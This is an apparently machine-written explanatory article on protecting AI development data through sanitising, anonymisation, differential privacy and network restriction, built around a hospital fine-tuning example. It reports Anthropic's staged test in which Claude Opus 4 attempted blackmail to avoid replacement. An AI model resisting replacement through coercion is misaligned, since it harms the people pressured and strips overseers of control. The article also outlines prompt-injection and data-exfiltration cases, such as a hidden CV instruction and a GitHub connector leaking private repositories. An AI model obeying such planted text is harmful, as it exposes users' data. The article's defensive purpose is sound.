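# Sanitising AI Development Data and Restricting What Language Models Can Reach

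## The two safeguards and what they protect

A development environment is the set of machines, datasets, code and accounts that a team uses to build, train and test an AI system, as distinct from the live product. Much of it is sensitive, because datasets often contain personal data (information about an identifiable person), and scripts and settings often contain secrets (the passwords, API keys, tokens and private keys that grant access to a system). An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another. Increasingly, language models also work in this environment, running commands and calling services on the team's behalf.

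Two safeguards limit the harm. Sanitising means removing, masking or replacing sensitive content in data before people or models use it, so that a leak exposes less. Access restriction means limiting which networks, internal services and APIs a model can reach, so that there are fewer ways for data to get out.

### Why the data is real

Ordinary software developers can typically work with fake data. Invented customers, for example, are enough to test an online shop's checkout page. A model trained on those customers would learn whatever was invented, so AI development needs real data. *Development-time threats*, a chapter of the AI security guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists this need first among the peculiarities of AI development. Because real data is typically sensitive, a company has to extend the protection around its live product to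 the environment where it builds the product.

Under Control 8.31 of ISO 27002, an international security standard, organisations should keep development, test and production environments separate. This keeps developers of ordinary software away from the real records, which sit in production. But in AI the sensitive data typically sits in the development environment, so the same separation doesn't keep developers away from it. OWASP recommends dividing the development environment further into separate areas for data preparation, training and application engineers, each open only to the people who need that data.

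Besides training data, a development environment holds source code, configuration, technical documentation and the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Third-party software, such as data-processing libraries and training frameworks, also runs there, often with access to the training data. Some data leaves the environment during normal work. Many generative models run in a cloud that another company manages, and a team that wants to fine-tune one (train it further on the team's own specialised material) has to send its documents there.

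### A hospital team as the running example

Developers can use real data without real names, and two hospitals have handled this differently. Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, used 14,479 letters that physicians at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany wrote between 2010 and 2023. They kept the letters complete, including the private details of patients and physicians, but removed all sensitive patient data for a smaller trial with 560 cases. To protect privacy, they trained an openly available model from Meta inside the hospital, so no letter had to go to an outside company. Training took about 58 hours on two graphics processors.

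Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, also kept all the processing in house, at the Cantonal Hospital Aarau in Switzerland. But they first pseudonymised the text, replacing identifiers with stand-ins that someone holding a key or table can reverse. Four physicians then tried to tell the fine-tuned model's discharge notes from human ones and were right 51.7% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Because all the text was pseudonymised, there is no model trained on raw text to compare with, so the result can't show how much pseudonymising lowered the notes' quality, if at all. It does suggest that a model can learn to write a convincing note without patients' names.

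The following sections use an example that combines details from both hospitals. A team uses the hospital's own machines to fine-tune a model on discharge letters, which describe a patient's stay for their next doctor. The example adds a coding agent, which writes the team's data-cleaning and training scripts, runs them and reads the error messages. An outside company runs the model that drives this agent.

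| Kind | What the team has | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 14,000 raw discharge letters, with names, dates, diagnoses, treatments and signatures | Source material |
| Data | A pseudonymised copy of the letters | Training and testing |
| Data | The table that links each stand-in to a patient | Tracing errors back to the original letter |
| Data | The weights of the fine-tuned model | The product itself |
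| Service | The patient record system | Supplies the letters |
| Service | A training server with two graphics processors | Runs the fine-tuning |
| Service | An internal code repository | Stores the scripts |
| Service | A public package registry | Supplies software libraries |
| Service | The outside company's API | Runs the model behind the agent |
| Credential | A read-only password for the record system | Exporting letters |
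| Credential | A login key for the training server | Starting training runs |
| Credential | A token for the code repository | Saving changes to scripts |
| Credential | An API key for the outside company | Paying for and using the agent's model |

### How a language model comes to act

A language model by itself only produces output. An agent is a language model in a program that carries out actions specified in the model's output. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. A tool call is a structured request from the model that names one of these tools and fills in its inputs.

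OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the process in five steps. The program sends the model a prompt along with the available tools, receives a tool call, and executes code on its own side using the inputs in the call. It then sends a second request that includes the result, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls, in which case the cycle repeats. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop and states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

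So the surrounding program determines what a tool call can do. Suppose the hospital's agent emits a command to list every table in the patient record system. The command works if the program runs on the hospital network and has the database password, but the same command from the same model returns an error if the program runs on an isolated machine without the password.

The damage a model can do also depends on how broad its tools are. A tool that returns the weather for a named city can do little damage whatever city the model fills in, but a shell tool, which runs arbitrary commands, can do anything its user account can do. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in inputs that the program already has. For instance, a refund function can take its order number from the code. OpenAI gives this advice to make tool calls more reliable, but following it also limits what a misled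 model can choose.

Each new request in the loop sends the model the earlier messages and tool results. When the hospital's agent opens a raw letter to find out why a script crashed, the text of that letter therefore goes to the outside company. This loses the privacy that Erlangen obtained by keeping everything local, even though nobody has attacked the system and the fine-tuning never left the building.

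Anthropic runs web searches, web fetches and some code on its own servers, and the customer only switches these tools on. The hospital's firewall would detect the connection to Anthropic but not the web pages the tools reach.

Teams usually narrow an agent's reach with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. They often control egress, the network traffic leaving an environment, with an allowlist of permitted destinations or actions. The allowlist blocks anything not expressly permitted, a rule called default deny. For the hospital's agent, an allowlist might include the package registry, the code repository and the outside company's API, but not the record system. The agent can't work without the outside company's API, so the allowlist can't stop letters from reaching that company inside prompts. Keeping raw letters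 out of the sandbox can prevent this.

### Two ways for a letter to leave

Data that enters a model during training or in a prompt can later leak out in an answer. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* describes a user receiving another user's personal data because the operator sanitised poorly. Training data can leak because of memorisation, in which a model retains pieces of the data in a form that can be extracted. *Learning to Diagnose Privately* (2026) warns that removing the obvious identifiers from radiology reports may leave device identifiers, medication names or revealing patterns that a model could memorise. Outsiders could combine these with other data to work out whom a sanitised record describes, which is called re-identification. Developers can instruct the model to withhold such details, but OWASP cautions that the model may not always follow this instruction.

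Data can also leak through an agent's access, even if the model has memorised none of it, because the agent can fetch the data and send it out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together make this easy: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. The last is hard to rule out, because data can leave through any tool that can make a web request, whether to call an API or load an image, or through a link that the user clicks.

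Willison's example from that spring is a connector that let agents use GitHub, the code-hosting service. It could read both private repositories and public issues, which an attacker could file, and it could create pull requests (proposed code changes) that carried the private material out. Willison reports that companies whose products had such flaws mostly fixed them by closing the channel that let data out.

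Sanitising helps against both kinds of leak, since neither a model nor an agent can disclose a name it never had. Access restriction does little about leaks through the model. If the finished hospital model has memorised a letter, it can reproduce the text for a doctor who is authorised to use the model, and a firewall won't prevent this. But sanitising can't remove the working credentials that scripts need to run, and if an agent sends out the record system's password, whoever receives it could use it to read the raw letters.

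### What sets a leak off

In prompt injection, an outsider puts text in material the model reads so that the model will follow it as if it were an instruction from its user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply.

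The comparison in the title is with an old attack on websites, in which a visitor types database commands into a form. Programmers can prevent that attack by having the database treat the visitor's text strictly as data. A language model can't separate data from instructions in this way. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and David C thinks the flaw may never have a complete fix. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. One rule of thumb in the same piece is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. This rule is awkward for the hospital's agent, which reads public documentation for software libraries, because the strangers who write that documentation have no privileges at the hospital.

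How often this happens is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* covers the ranking of risks that OWASP published in August 2026. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first again, though it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean exploits reach the public record. That may be right, but the record would look the same if practitioners overrated the threat. Disclosure of sensitive information came second, and practitioners' views of that risk closely match the recorded incidents.

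Insiders can expose the letters without using a trick. A disgruntled employee can copy them, and a careless one can paste them into a chatbot to get a summary. Outside software can bring in compromised components, such as a tampered data-processing library that runs next to the training data and can read it. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* raises the same concern about agents, whose tools and prompts may come from a compromised supplier.

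That leaves the model's own unwanted actions. Some are errors, such as deleting the wrong files after an ambiguous request, while others look more like misconduct. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* describes a staged test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often attempted blackmail. Anthropic later tested 16 models in total and reported in June 2025 that the problem was not unique to its own models. The setting was fictional, but in the summer of 2026 models under test reached real systems.

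### The controls as RAND words them

Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, collected security measures for each phase of an AI system's life. The research organisation RAND published the guide in February 2026. Three of its controls state the two safeguards:

- MT.PPT-1, in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*: "Embed anonymization, pseudonymization, and data minimization in model training processes".
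- II.DPPC-2, in RAND's *Operate*: "Implement tokenization and pattern matching to detect and redact sensitive information before processing."
- II.NSS-2, also in RAND's chapter on operation: "Restrict LLMs' access to network resources, internal services, and APIs to mitigate insider threats."

Anonymisation aims to make data impossible to trace back to a person, and minimisation means keeping only the data the task needs. Tokenisation here most likely means replacing a sensitive value with a stand-in, not splitting text into tokens for a language model. Supporting measures in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* include storing API keys in a secret manager and training staff not to enter sensitive information.

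RAND places the access restriction under network security and segmentation but says its purpose is to mitigate insider threats. This seems odd at first, because none of the four threats it lists beside the control is a malicious employee. The four are unrestricted access to sensitive business flows, insecure plugins, excessive agency (a model having more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs) and server-side request forgery (making a trusted server send a request that the attacker could not send directly).

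The wording probably comes from OWASP's *LLM10*, an older entry on model theft that contains almost the same sentence. In that entry, the insider is a disgruntled employee who leaks the model. But the entry also says the restriction governs what the application itself "has access to", and RAND's own explanation describes limiting a model's ability to interact autonomously with sensitive resources. On that reading, the model is the insider because it runs inside the network with valid credentials and may do harm with them, either through its own error or because of text planted by an outsider.

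RAND's guide lists II.NSS-2 among the measures for models that an organisation integrates into its internal products, and repeats it for external ones. For training, RAND asks teams to isolate the environment and to enforce least privilege, giving each person or program only the access its task needs. Both the internal-product and the training measures apply to a coding agent, because it is an internal product that works where the training data is stored. The hospital team would therefore have to apply II.NSS-2 months before its own model goes live. It would also have to decide for itself whether the agent may reach the record system, since II.NSS-2 doesn't specify any destinations.

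## Before language models: masking records and separating networks

Hospitals and banks shared records with researchers, software testers and outside companies long before anyone trained a language model on them. They usually deleted names, addresses and phone numbers first, believing this made the records anonymous. Network engineers took a similar shortcut by putting a firewall around the company's network and treating the machines inside it as trusted. By 2008, researchers had shown that a record without a name can still be traced to one person. The practice of trusting machines inside the network lasted longer, and a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One shows the damage it could do.

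### Five ways to disguise a record

Suppose a hospital's admissions table has a row for Maria Keller, with her insurance number, birth date (14 March 1961), postcode (91054) and diagnosis (pneumonia).

Suppression deletes a value or a whole row. A medical researcher doesn't need patients' names, but can't study how pneumonia varies with age if their birth dates are deleted. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2002) warns in *k-Anonymity* that suppression can distort overall statistics so much that the data becomes practically useless.

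Generalisation replaces a value with a coarser one. A birth date becomes 1961, or "aged 50 to 59", and a postcode becomes 910xx. Every row is still true and researchers can still see broad trends, but they can no longer see that an infection is concentrated in one small district.

Pseudonymisation replaces the name and insurance number with a stand-in such as P-4821 and reuses it each time Keller returns, so a researcher can still see that P-4821 came back after nine days. Her birth date and postcode remain unchanged. Instead of keeping a linking table, some teams compute the stand-in by hashing the value, using a fixed function that is easy to compute and very hard to invert. Without a secret key, hashing is weak protection for anything with few possible values. A century has only about 36,500 birth dates, so an attacker can hash all of them in less than a second and look for the match.

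Tokenisation with a vault is a narrower form of pseudonymisation, common for payment card numbers. A company replaces each number with a random token, often of the same length so that older software still accepts it, and stores the pairs in a separately guarded database, the vault. A random token has no mathematical relation to the number, so a thief who takes only tokens cannot work out the card numbers. Records for the same card can still be matched if the vault gives a repeated number the same token each time. The tokens lose any meaning the digits carried, such as which bank issued the card. The company must also protect the vault, because it can be used to turn every token back into its card number.

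Synthetic test records don't describe real people. A programmer writes rules for valid dates and insurance numbers, and software generates as many rows as the test needs. These records have the right format, which is enough to test whether a form accepts a birthday on 29 February, but they lose the relations between columns, so a newborn may be listed as taking blood pressure tablets. Fitting the generator to real records restores some of those relations but also some of the privacy risk, because the generator may reproduce an unusual patient's record.

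### What a birth date gives away

Most of these methods leave some ordinary facts in the records, and in the 1990s few data holders worried about that. The Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, had records on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred fields for each medical visit. It believed the data was anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry.

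Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, postcode, birth date and sex, and the medical data also included the last three. The state's governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the voter list had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of those three in his postcode, so Sweeney could identify his medical records.

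A combination of facts that singles someone out in this way is a quasi-identifier. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated how many people were exposed like Weld by counting residents in summaries of the 1990 US census, without matching any records. For example, people aged 19 to 24 can have 4,380 combinations of birth date and sex (365 days, six years, two sexes). If a postcode had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, Sweeney counted all of them as likely to be unique. This gave 216 million people out of 248 million, or 87% of the population. The figure was 53% when the town replaced the postcode, and 18% when the county did.

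The famous 87% figure is probably too high. Golle (2006) repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the difference, but suspected the way the 1990 census grouped its data. Sweeney's counting rule may also be part of the explanation. If there are exactly 4,380 people and 4,380 possible combinations, the rule counts all of them as unique, but if the people fall into combinations at random, only about 37% will have one to themselves.

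Golle's figures also show that generalisation can work well. Replacing the full birth date with month and year cut the share of people who were unique from 63% to 4.2%, and keeping only the year cut it to 0.2%. Older people were easier to single out because fewer people share their age, which matters for hospital records because many patients are older.

To identify someone who is unique in a census, an attacker also needs a list with that person's name on it. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports how Sweeney's team tested this on 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had shared DNA data without their names. About 579 had given their postcode, birth date and sex, and the team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. The 42% is lower than either census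 estimate, but still too high for the data to be called anonymous.

### Hiding each patient in a group

Sweeney and the computer scientist Pierangela Samarati developed k-anonymity as a remedy. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. Someone who knows those values for a patient then can't narrow the search to fewer than k rows.

*ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, uses invented records from a hospital in upstate New York. Eight of them are enough to show the method. Postcode, age and nationality form the quasi-identifier, and the hospital has to protect each patient's medical condition.

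| Row | Original postcode, age, nationality | Released postcode, age, nationality | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13053, 28, Russian | 130xx, under 30, hidden | Heart disease |
| 2 | 13068, 29, American | 130xx, under 30, hidden | Heart disease |
| 3 | 13068, 21, Japanese | 130xx, under 30, hidden | Viral infection |
| 4 | 13053, 23, American | 130xx, under 30, hidden | Viral infection |
| 5 | 13053, 31, American | 130xx, 30 to 39, hidden | Cancer |
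| 6 | 13053, 37, Indian | 130xx, 30 to 39, hidden | Cancer |
| 7 | 13068, 36, Japanese | 130xx, 30 to 39, hidden | Cancer |
| 8 | 13068, 35, American | 130xx, 30 to 39, hidden | Cancer |

In the original columns no two rows are alike, so k is 1. Alice has seen an ambulance collect her neighbour Bob, a 31-year-old American in postcode 13053, and only row 5 fits him. In the released columns rows 5 to 8 all fit, so k is 4 and Alice can't tell which row is Bob's. She still learns that he has cancer, because all four patients do.

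This can happen by chance even in a large table. Machanavajjhala and colleagues imagine 60,000 records in groups of five, with three possible conditions. If the conditions are equally common and unrelated to the other columns, the chance that all five people in a group have the same condition is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would be uniform, exposing the conditions of about 740 people.

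Outside knowledge can also reveal a person's diagnosis when the records in a group list different ones. Alice knows that the record of her 21-year-old Japanese friend Umeko is among rows 1 to 4, so Umeko has either heart disease or a viral infection. Heart disease is very rare among Japanese people, so Alice concludes that Umeko has the infection.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a fix called ℓ-diversity, which requires each group to contain a good spread of sensitive values (in the simplest version, at least ℓ different ones). The hospital could do this by merging the two groups into one with ages 21 to 37. Alice would then find cancer in four of eight matching rows, which still tells her a good deal about Bob. Merging would also stop researchers from seeing that all the cancer patients were in their thirties.

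### The Netflix ratings

Both k-anonymity and ℓ-diversity depend on the data holder knowing which columns an outsider could match. Sweeney stated this as an assumption and accepted that a data holder could get it wrong. The assumption is reasonable for a table of postcodes and ages but unrealistic for data that records hundreds of small facts about each person.

In October 2006 the film rental company Netflix published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had replaced the customers' identities but kept the films, ratings and dates. Netflix told contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find their own records, because the data was a small sample and the company had altered some of it.

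*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) tested this with a program that scores every record by how well it fits a few things an attacker might know about a subscriber. A match on an obscure film counts for more than a match on a blockbuster. The program reports a match only if the best score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the second best.

They tested the program by giving it a few ratings from a record in the dataset, with errors added, and checking whether it found that record. Eight ratings singled out 99% of subscribers, even when two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days singled out 68%. Without dates, six correct ratings out of eight still identified 84% if the films were outside the 500 most rated, and an office conversation about films could reveal that much.

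These figures show how distinctive the records are, but not how many subscribers an outsider could have named, which depends on what people reveal elsewhere. To try to identify subscribers, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the data with public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), whose terms of use limited them to a few dozen users. They found two matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above their next-best candidates. Nobody confirmed the two identities, and Narayanan and Shmatikov call the exercise a proof of concept. The result was worrying because one user's private ratings suggested political and religious views that the public ratings did not.

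Netflix's alterations made little difference. Narayanan and Shmatikov found two of their acquaintances in the data and compared the published ratings with the originals. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one, and 5 of 229 for the other. Heavier changes would have protected people better but spoiled the data for the contest. K-anonymity would not have helped either. Most subscribers had no close counterpart in the whole dataset, so making even five of them look alike would have meant erasing most of their ratings.

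A discharge letter is more like a Netflix record than a row in Sweeney's tables. It lists drugs, procedures, test results and dates, and the combination may fit only one patient. Matching such facts in free text used to take a person with patience, but language models have since made it much easier.

### Differential privacy

Publishing only totals can still reveal facts about individuals. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) give the example of counting the people in a medical database who have the sickle cell trait, then counting those with the trait who are not named X. Both counts cover a large group, but subtracting the second from the first reveals whether X has the trait.

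Differential privacy deals with this by adding randomness to the answers and limiting how much any one person can affect them. The definition comes from a 2006 paper, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, revised. Let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes one extra person. Let M be a randomised computation. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

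$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(x') \in S]$$

In words, adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. The parameter ε (epsilon) therefore measures how much privacy a person can lose, and choosing its value is a policy decision. At ε = 0 the factor is 1, so nobody's data has any effect and the output is useless. At 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and at 1 it is about 2.7. At 10 it is over 22,000, which is too high to be a meaningful limit.

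An old survey method uses randomness to protect people without ruining the result. Each person secretly flips a coin before answering an embarrassing yes-or-no question. They tell the truth if it lands tails, but if it lands heads they flip again and report "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes will report yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no will do so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A single "yes" doesn't prove that the person's true answer is yes, but the total can be used to estimate the true share. If 350 of 1,000 people report yes, the estimate is 2 × 0.35 − 0.5, or 20%.

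Dwork and colleagues showed that a database's answer needs enough added noise to hide the largest change that one person could cause. One patient changes a count of diabetics by at most one, so random noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough, which is about 10 patients at ε = 0.1. Noise of that size hardly matters in a count of several thousand, but it makes a count on a ward of twelve meaningless.

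The limit holds whatever else an attacker knows, so the hospital no longer has to guess which voter lists or film ratings are in circulation. But it must count the questions it answers, because their epsilons add up. Ten answers at 0.1 each add up to 1. Dwork and Roth point out that overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy under any method.

The guarantee does not protect people from the consequences of a study's general findings. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one entry. If the hospital protects single letters at a given ε, a patient with five letters is protected only at 5ε.

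Differential privacy limits what a computation's output can reveal and doesn't clean the records that go in. Dwork and colleagues proved that a single sanitised release can't answer every reasonable question about the data accurately unless the database is enormous, so someone has to decide in advance what the release is for. A hospital can therefore use differential privacy to publish statistics, but would struggle to use it to produce a readable set of 14,000 discharge letters. Researchers later applied the same limit to training, where the output is the model's weights.

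In March 2025, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described differential privacy as relatively mature and said that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau had used it successfully. It also said that a lack of standards made vendors' promises hard to judge. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

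### Walls inside the network

In *k-Anonymity*, Sweeney distinguished masking records from computer security. Access control limits who may receive data, but it can't stop recipients from drawing conclusions from it.

Segmentation divides a network into zones and puts a firewall between them. The firewall checks each connection against a list of rules, which typically name a source, a destination and a type of service. In the hospital, one rule might let the data-preparation machines connect to the patient record system's database. Default deny makes mistakes in the list easier to find, because if an engineer forgets to permit a connection, a program stops working and somebody complains. If connections are allowed by default, one that an engineer forgets to prohibit can stay open for years without anybody noticing.

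Least privilege applies the same caution to accounts, which is why the hospital team's login for the record system only lets them read records. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out both ideas in 1975.

In practice, many companies protected the edge of their network well but put few barriers inside it. Internal services often answered any request from an internal address, sometimes without requiring a password, because companies assumed outsiders couldn't get in. In 2013 attackers entered the network of the US retailer Target with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, which had no need for access to the tills. From there they reached the tills and collected about 40 million payment card numbers.

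Better segmentation would have made that attack harder. But a firewall rule of this kind can only filter requests by machine, regardless of why the machine is making them or on whose behalf.

### Capital One and the metadata address

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) exploits this. Many servers fetch content for visitors, such as an image at an address the visitor enters. If the server doesn't check the address, the visitor can enter one that only works inside the company's network. The internal service then receives the request from a machine it trusts, and its response may go back to the visitor.

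A machine rented from a cloud provider can request information about itself from 169.254.169.254, an internal address that outsiders can't reach directly. Programs use this metadata service to find out the machine's name or region and to get temporary credentials for the provider's other services, so nobody has to store a password on the machine. But in early 2019, Amazon's version gave those credentials to any program on the machine that sent a simple request.

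That March a former Amazon engineer found that Capital One, which ran on Amazon's cloud, had misconfigured a web application firewall, a program that screens requests to a website. The attacker made the firewall pass a request to the metadata service, which returned temporary credentials for the role Capital One had assigned to the firewall. The attacker used these credentials to list the company's cloud storage and copy data from more than 700 folders. The data covered about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of whom had applied for credit cards. Capital One learned of the theft in July, when an outsider emailed to say that its data appeared to be on GitHub.

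The storage service had worked as designed, since the credentials were valid. The larger failure was the role's broad permissions, because a program that screens web traffic has no obvious need to read millions of credit card applications. With a narrower role, the same trick would have exposed very little data.

Sanitising the data also helped. Capital One had encrypted it, but the attacker had enough access to decrypt it. The company had also tokenised most Social Security and account numbers, using separate keys, and said those stayed protected. About 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 linked bank account numbers were still exposed.

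In November 2019 Amazon released a stricter metadata service. The new version requires a program to obtain a session token with a different type of request, then include the token in a header (an extra field) when it asks for anything else. Most SSRF flaws let an attacker choose the address but not the type of request or its headers, so these attacks usually fail against the new version. The old version remained available, and customers had to turn it off. A defender can also block the metadata service's address for programs that don't need it. These defences matter again now that agents fetch web addresses for their users.

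### Zero trust

NIST had already drafted an alternative to the older approach, and published the final version on 11 August 2020. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) sets out general designs for such a network. Cyber Defense Magazine's *NIST Launches Zero Trust Architecture* explains that users and machines get no implicit trust "based solely on their physical or network location". The definition reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* calls for least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised", which means engineers should plan as if an intruder were already inside.

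The change also had a practical reason. An earlier draft of NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* pointed to remote users and cloud systems, which are outside any boundary the company owns, so defences around the office network do little for a laptop at home that connects to a rented server.

In a typical design, a gateway stands in front of each resource. When a request arrives, a policy service checks which person or program is making it, what state their machine is in, and whether they have permission for that specific action. If the request is allowed, the gateway opens a connection for that purpose only. In the hospital, a training script could read the pseudonymised letters, but the gateway would refuse it access to the table that links stand-ins to patients, even if both were on the same server. An ordinary firewall between zones would not distinguish the two requests.

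This takes a lot of work, because someone has to write and maintain a policy for every resource. It also would have stopped the Capital One theft only if the firewall had a narrower role, or if a rule blocked the use of that role's credentials from outside the company's own machines. A policy service that checked only for valid credentials would have let the attacker in.

Given the older work, the hospital team should not treat a discharge letter as anonymous just because the name is gone, or a request as permitted just because it comes from the hospital's own training server.

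## 2019 to 2023: models are found to memorise their training data

Masking and network separation protect records where a company stores them, but training a language model on those records can create a second copy in the model's weights, even if nobody intends it. Training software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction for the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the real one more likely. A model that had memorised the whole training set would predict every token in it correctly, so training favours memorisation wherever the model has the capacity for it.

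The copy in the model's weights is incomplete and hard to inspect, but the controls on the original don't apply to it. Deleting a letter from the hospital's record system doesn't change the weights. If only four people are allowed to open the raw letters but 300 doctors can use the finished model, some of those doctors could see text from letters they aren't allowed to read.

Experiments published between 2018 and 2023 showed that large models memorise training data. Many researchers had thought these models wouldn't, because they associated memorisation with overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new text. Large models trained on huge datasets barely overfit.

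### Planting a secret

For *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first three digits of the number, the model's most likely continuation was the remaining six digits. The model was too small to hold the whole dataset. In a similar test, they compressed the weights to a quarter of their size and could still extract the planted number.

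They then turned this into a general test, which they presented at a security conference in 2019. The tester plants a canary, a random sequence named after the birds that miners took underground, in the training data. Because it is random, a model can't work it out from general knowledge of the language, and learning it doesn't help with the task. After training, the tester lists all the values the canary could have had, sorts them by how likely the model finds each one, and looks up the position of the real one. The score is called exposure:

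$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the canary})$$

Suppose the hospital team adds "The code for the medicine cabinet is 4271" to one training letter. There are 10,000 possible four-digit codes, and log₂ of 10,000 is about 13.3. If 4271 ranks 5,000th in the model's list, its exposure is 1, which is typical for a code the model has never seen. If it ranks tenth, its exposure is 13.3 − 3.3, or 10, and a thief who tries codes in the model's order needs ten attempts instead of about 5,000. If it ranks first, its exposure is 13.3, the maximum.

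Carlini and colleagues used nine-digit numbers, which allow a billion candidates and a maximum exposure of about 30. Their canary, 281265017, ranked first, and the second-ranked number differed from it by one digit. A casual user who typed "The random number is" would probably not have seen the canary, because the model's most likely first digit was 0. Exposure therefore measures what a persistent attacker could find. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which still uses canaries and exposure to test fine-tuned models, measures actual recovery separately.

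High exposure did mean that a canary could be extracted. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search program that tries the model's most likely digits first, and it recovered every canary with an estimated exposure above 33 and none below 31. (The estimates can exceed 30 because they come from a curve fitted to a sample of candidates.) They also trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which had become public during an investigation of the collapsed energy company. The program recovered three of ten credit card and social security numbers in those emails.

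The results also show that models can memorise without overfitting. In one run, exposure peaked after ten passes through the data, when the model was best at predicting new text. Standard remedies for overfitting had no effect on exposure.

Memorisation was much weaker in Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on the messages of millions of users. The testers planted canaries among a billion training sequences. The rarest showed no measurable memorisation, and even one that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. The hospital can't assume its model will memorise as little, because it has only about 14,000 letters and will probably train on them several times.

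### GPT-2 and the open web

Canaries are artificial, and most of these models were tiny. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) next tested GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They chose it because both the model and the pages were public, which limited the harm from anything they found.

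For "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2020), researchers generated 600,000 pieces of text with GPT-2 and selected 1,800 to which it assigned a suspiciously high probability, for instance because a smaller model assigned the same words a much lower one. The researchers searched for each of the 1,800 online, and OpenAI checked them against GPT-2's training data. These checks identified 604 as memorised.

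Much of this was harmless, such as news headlines and software licences. But 46 pieces named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another gave the usernames of six people in a chat that appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 could also reproduce 1,450 lines of source code and some text that had since disappeared from its original web page.

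The 604 pieces are about 0.1% of what GPT-2 generated, but this is a loose lower bound because nobody checked 598,200 of the samples. Memorising text found in only one training document can sound more alarming than it is, because the document may repeat that text many times. The random strings that Carlini and colleagues list from single documents occurred between 10 and 311 times in them.

One such document was a long list of Reddit links, and how often a link was repeated strongly affected whether GPT-2 reproduced it. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times, and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version, with about a twelfth of the parameters, reproduced none of the tested links without extra hints.

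### Size, repetition and the length of the prompt

To measure these effects properly, researchers needed a model whose training data they could search. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on The Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. They gave each model the beginning of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

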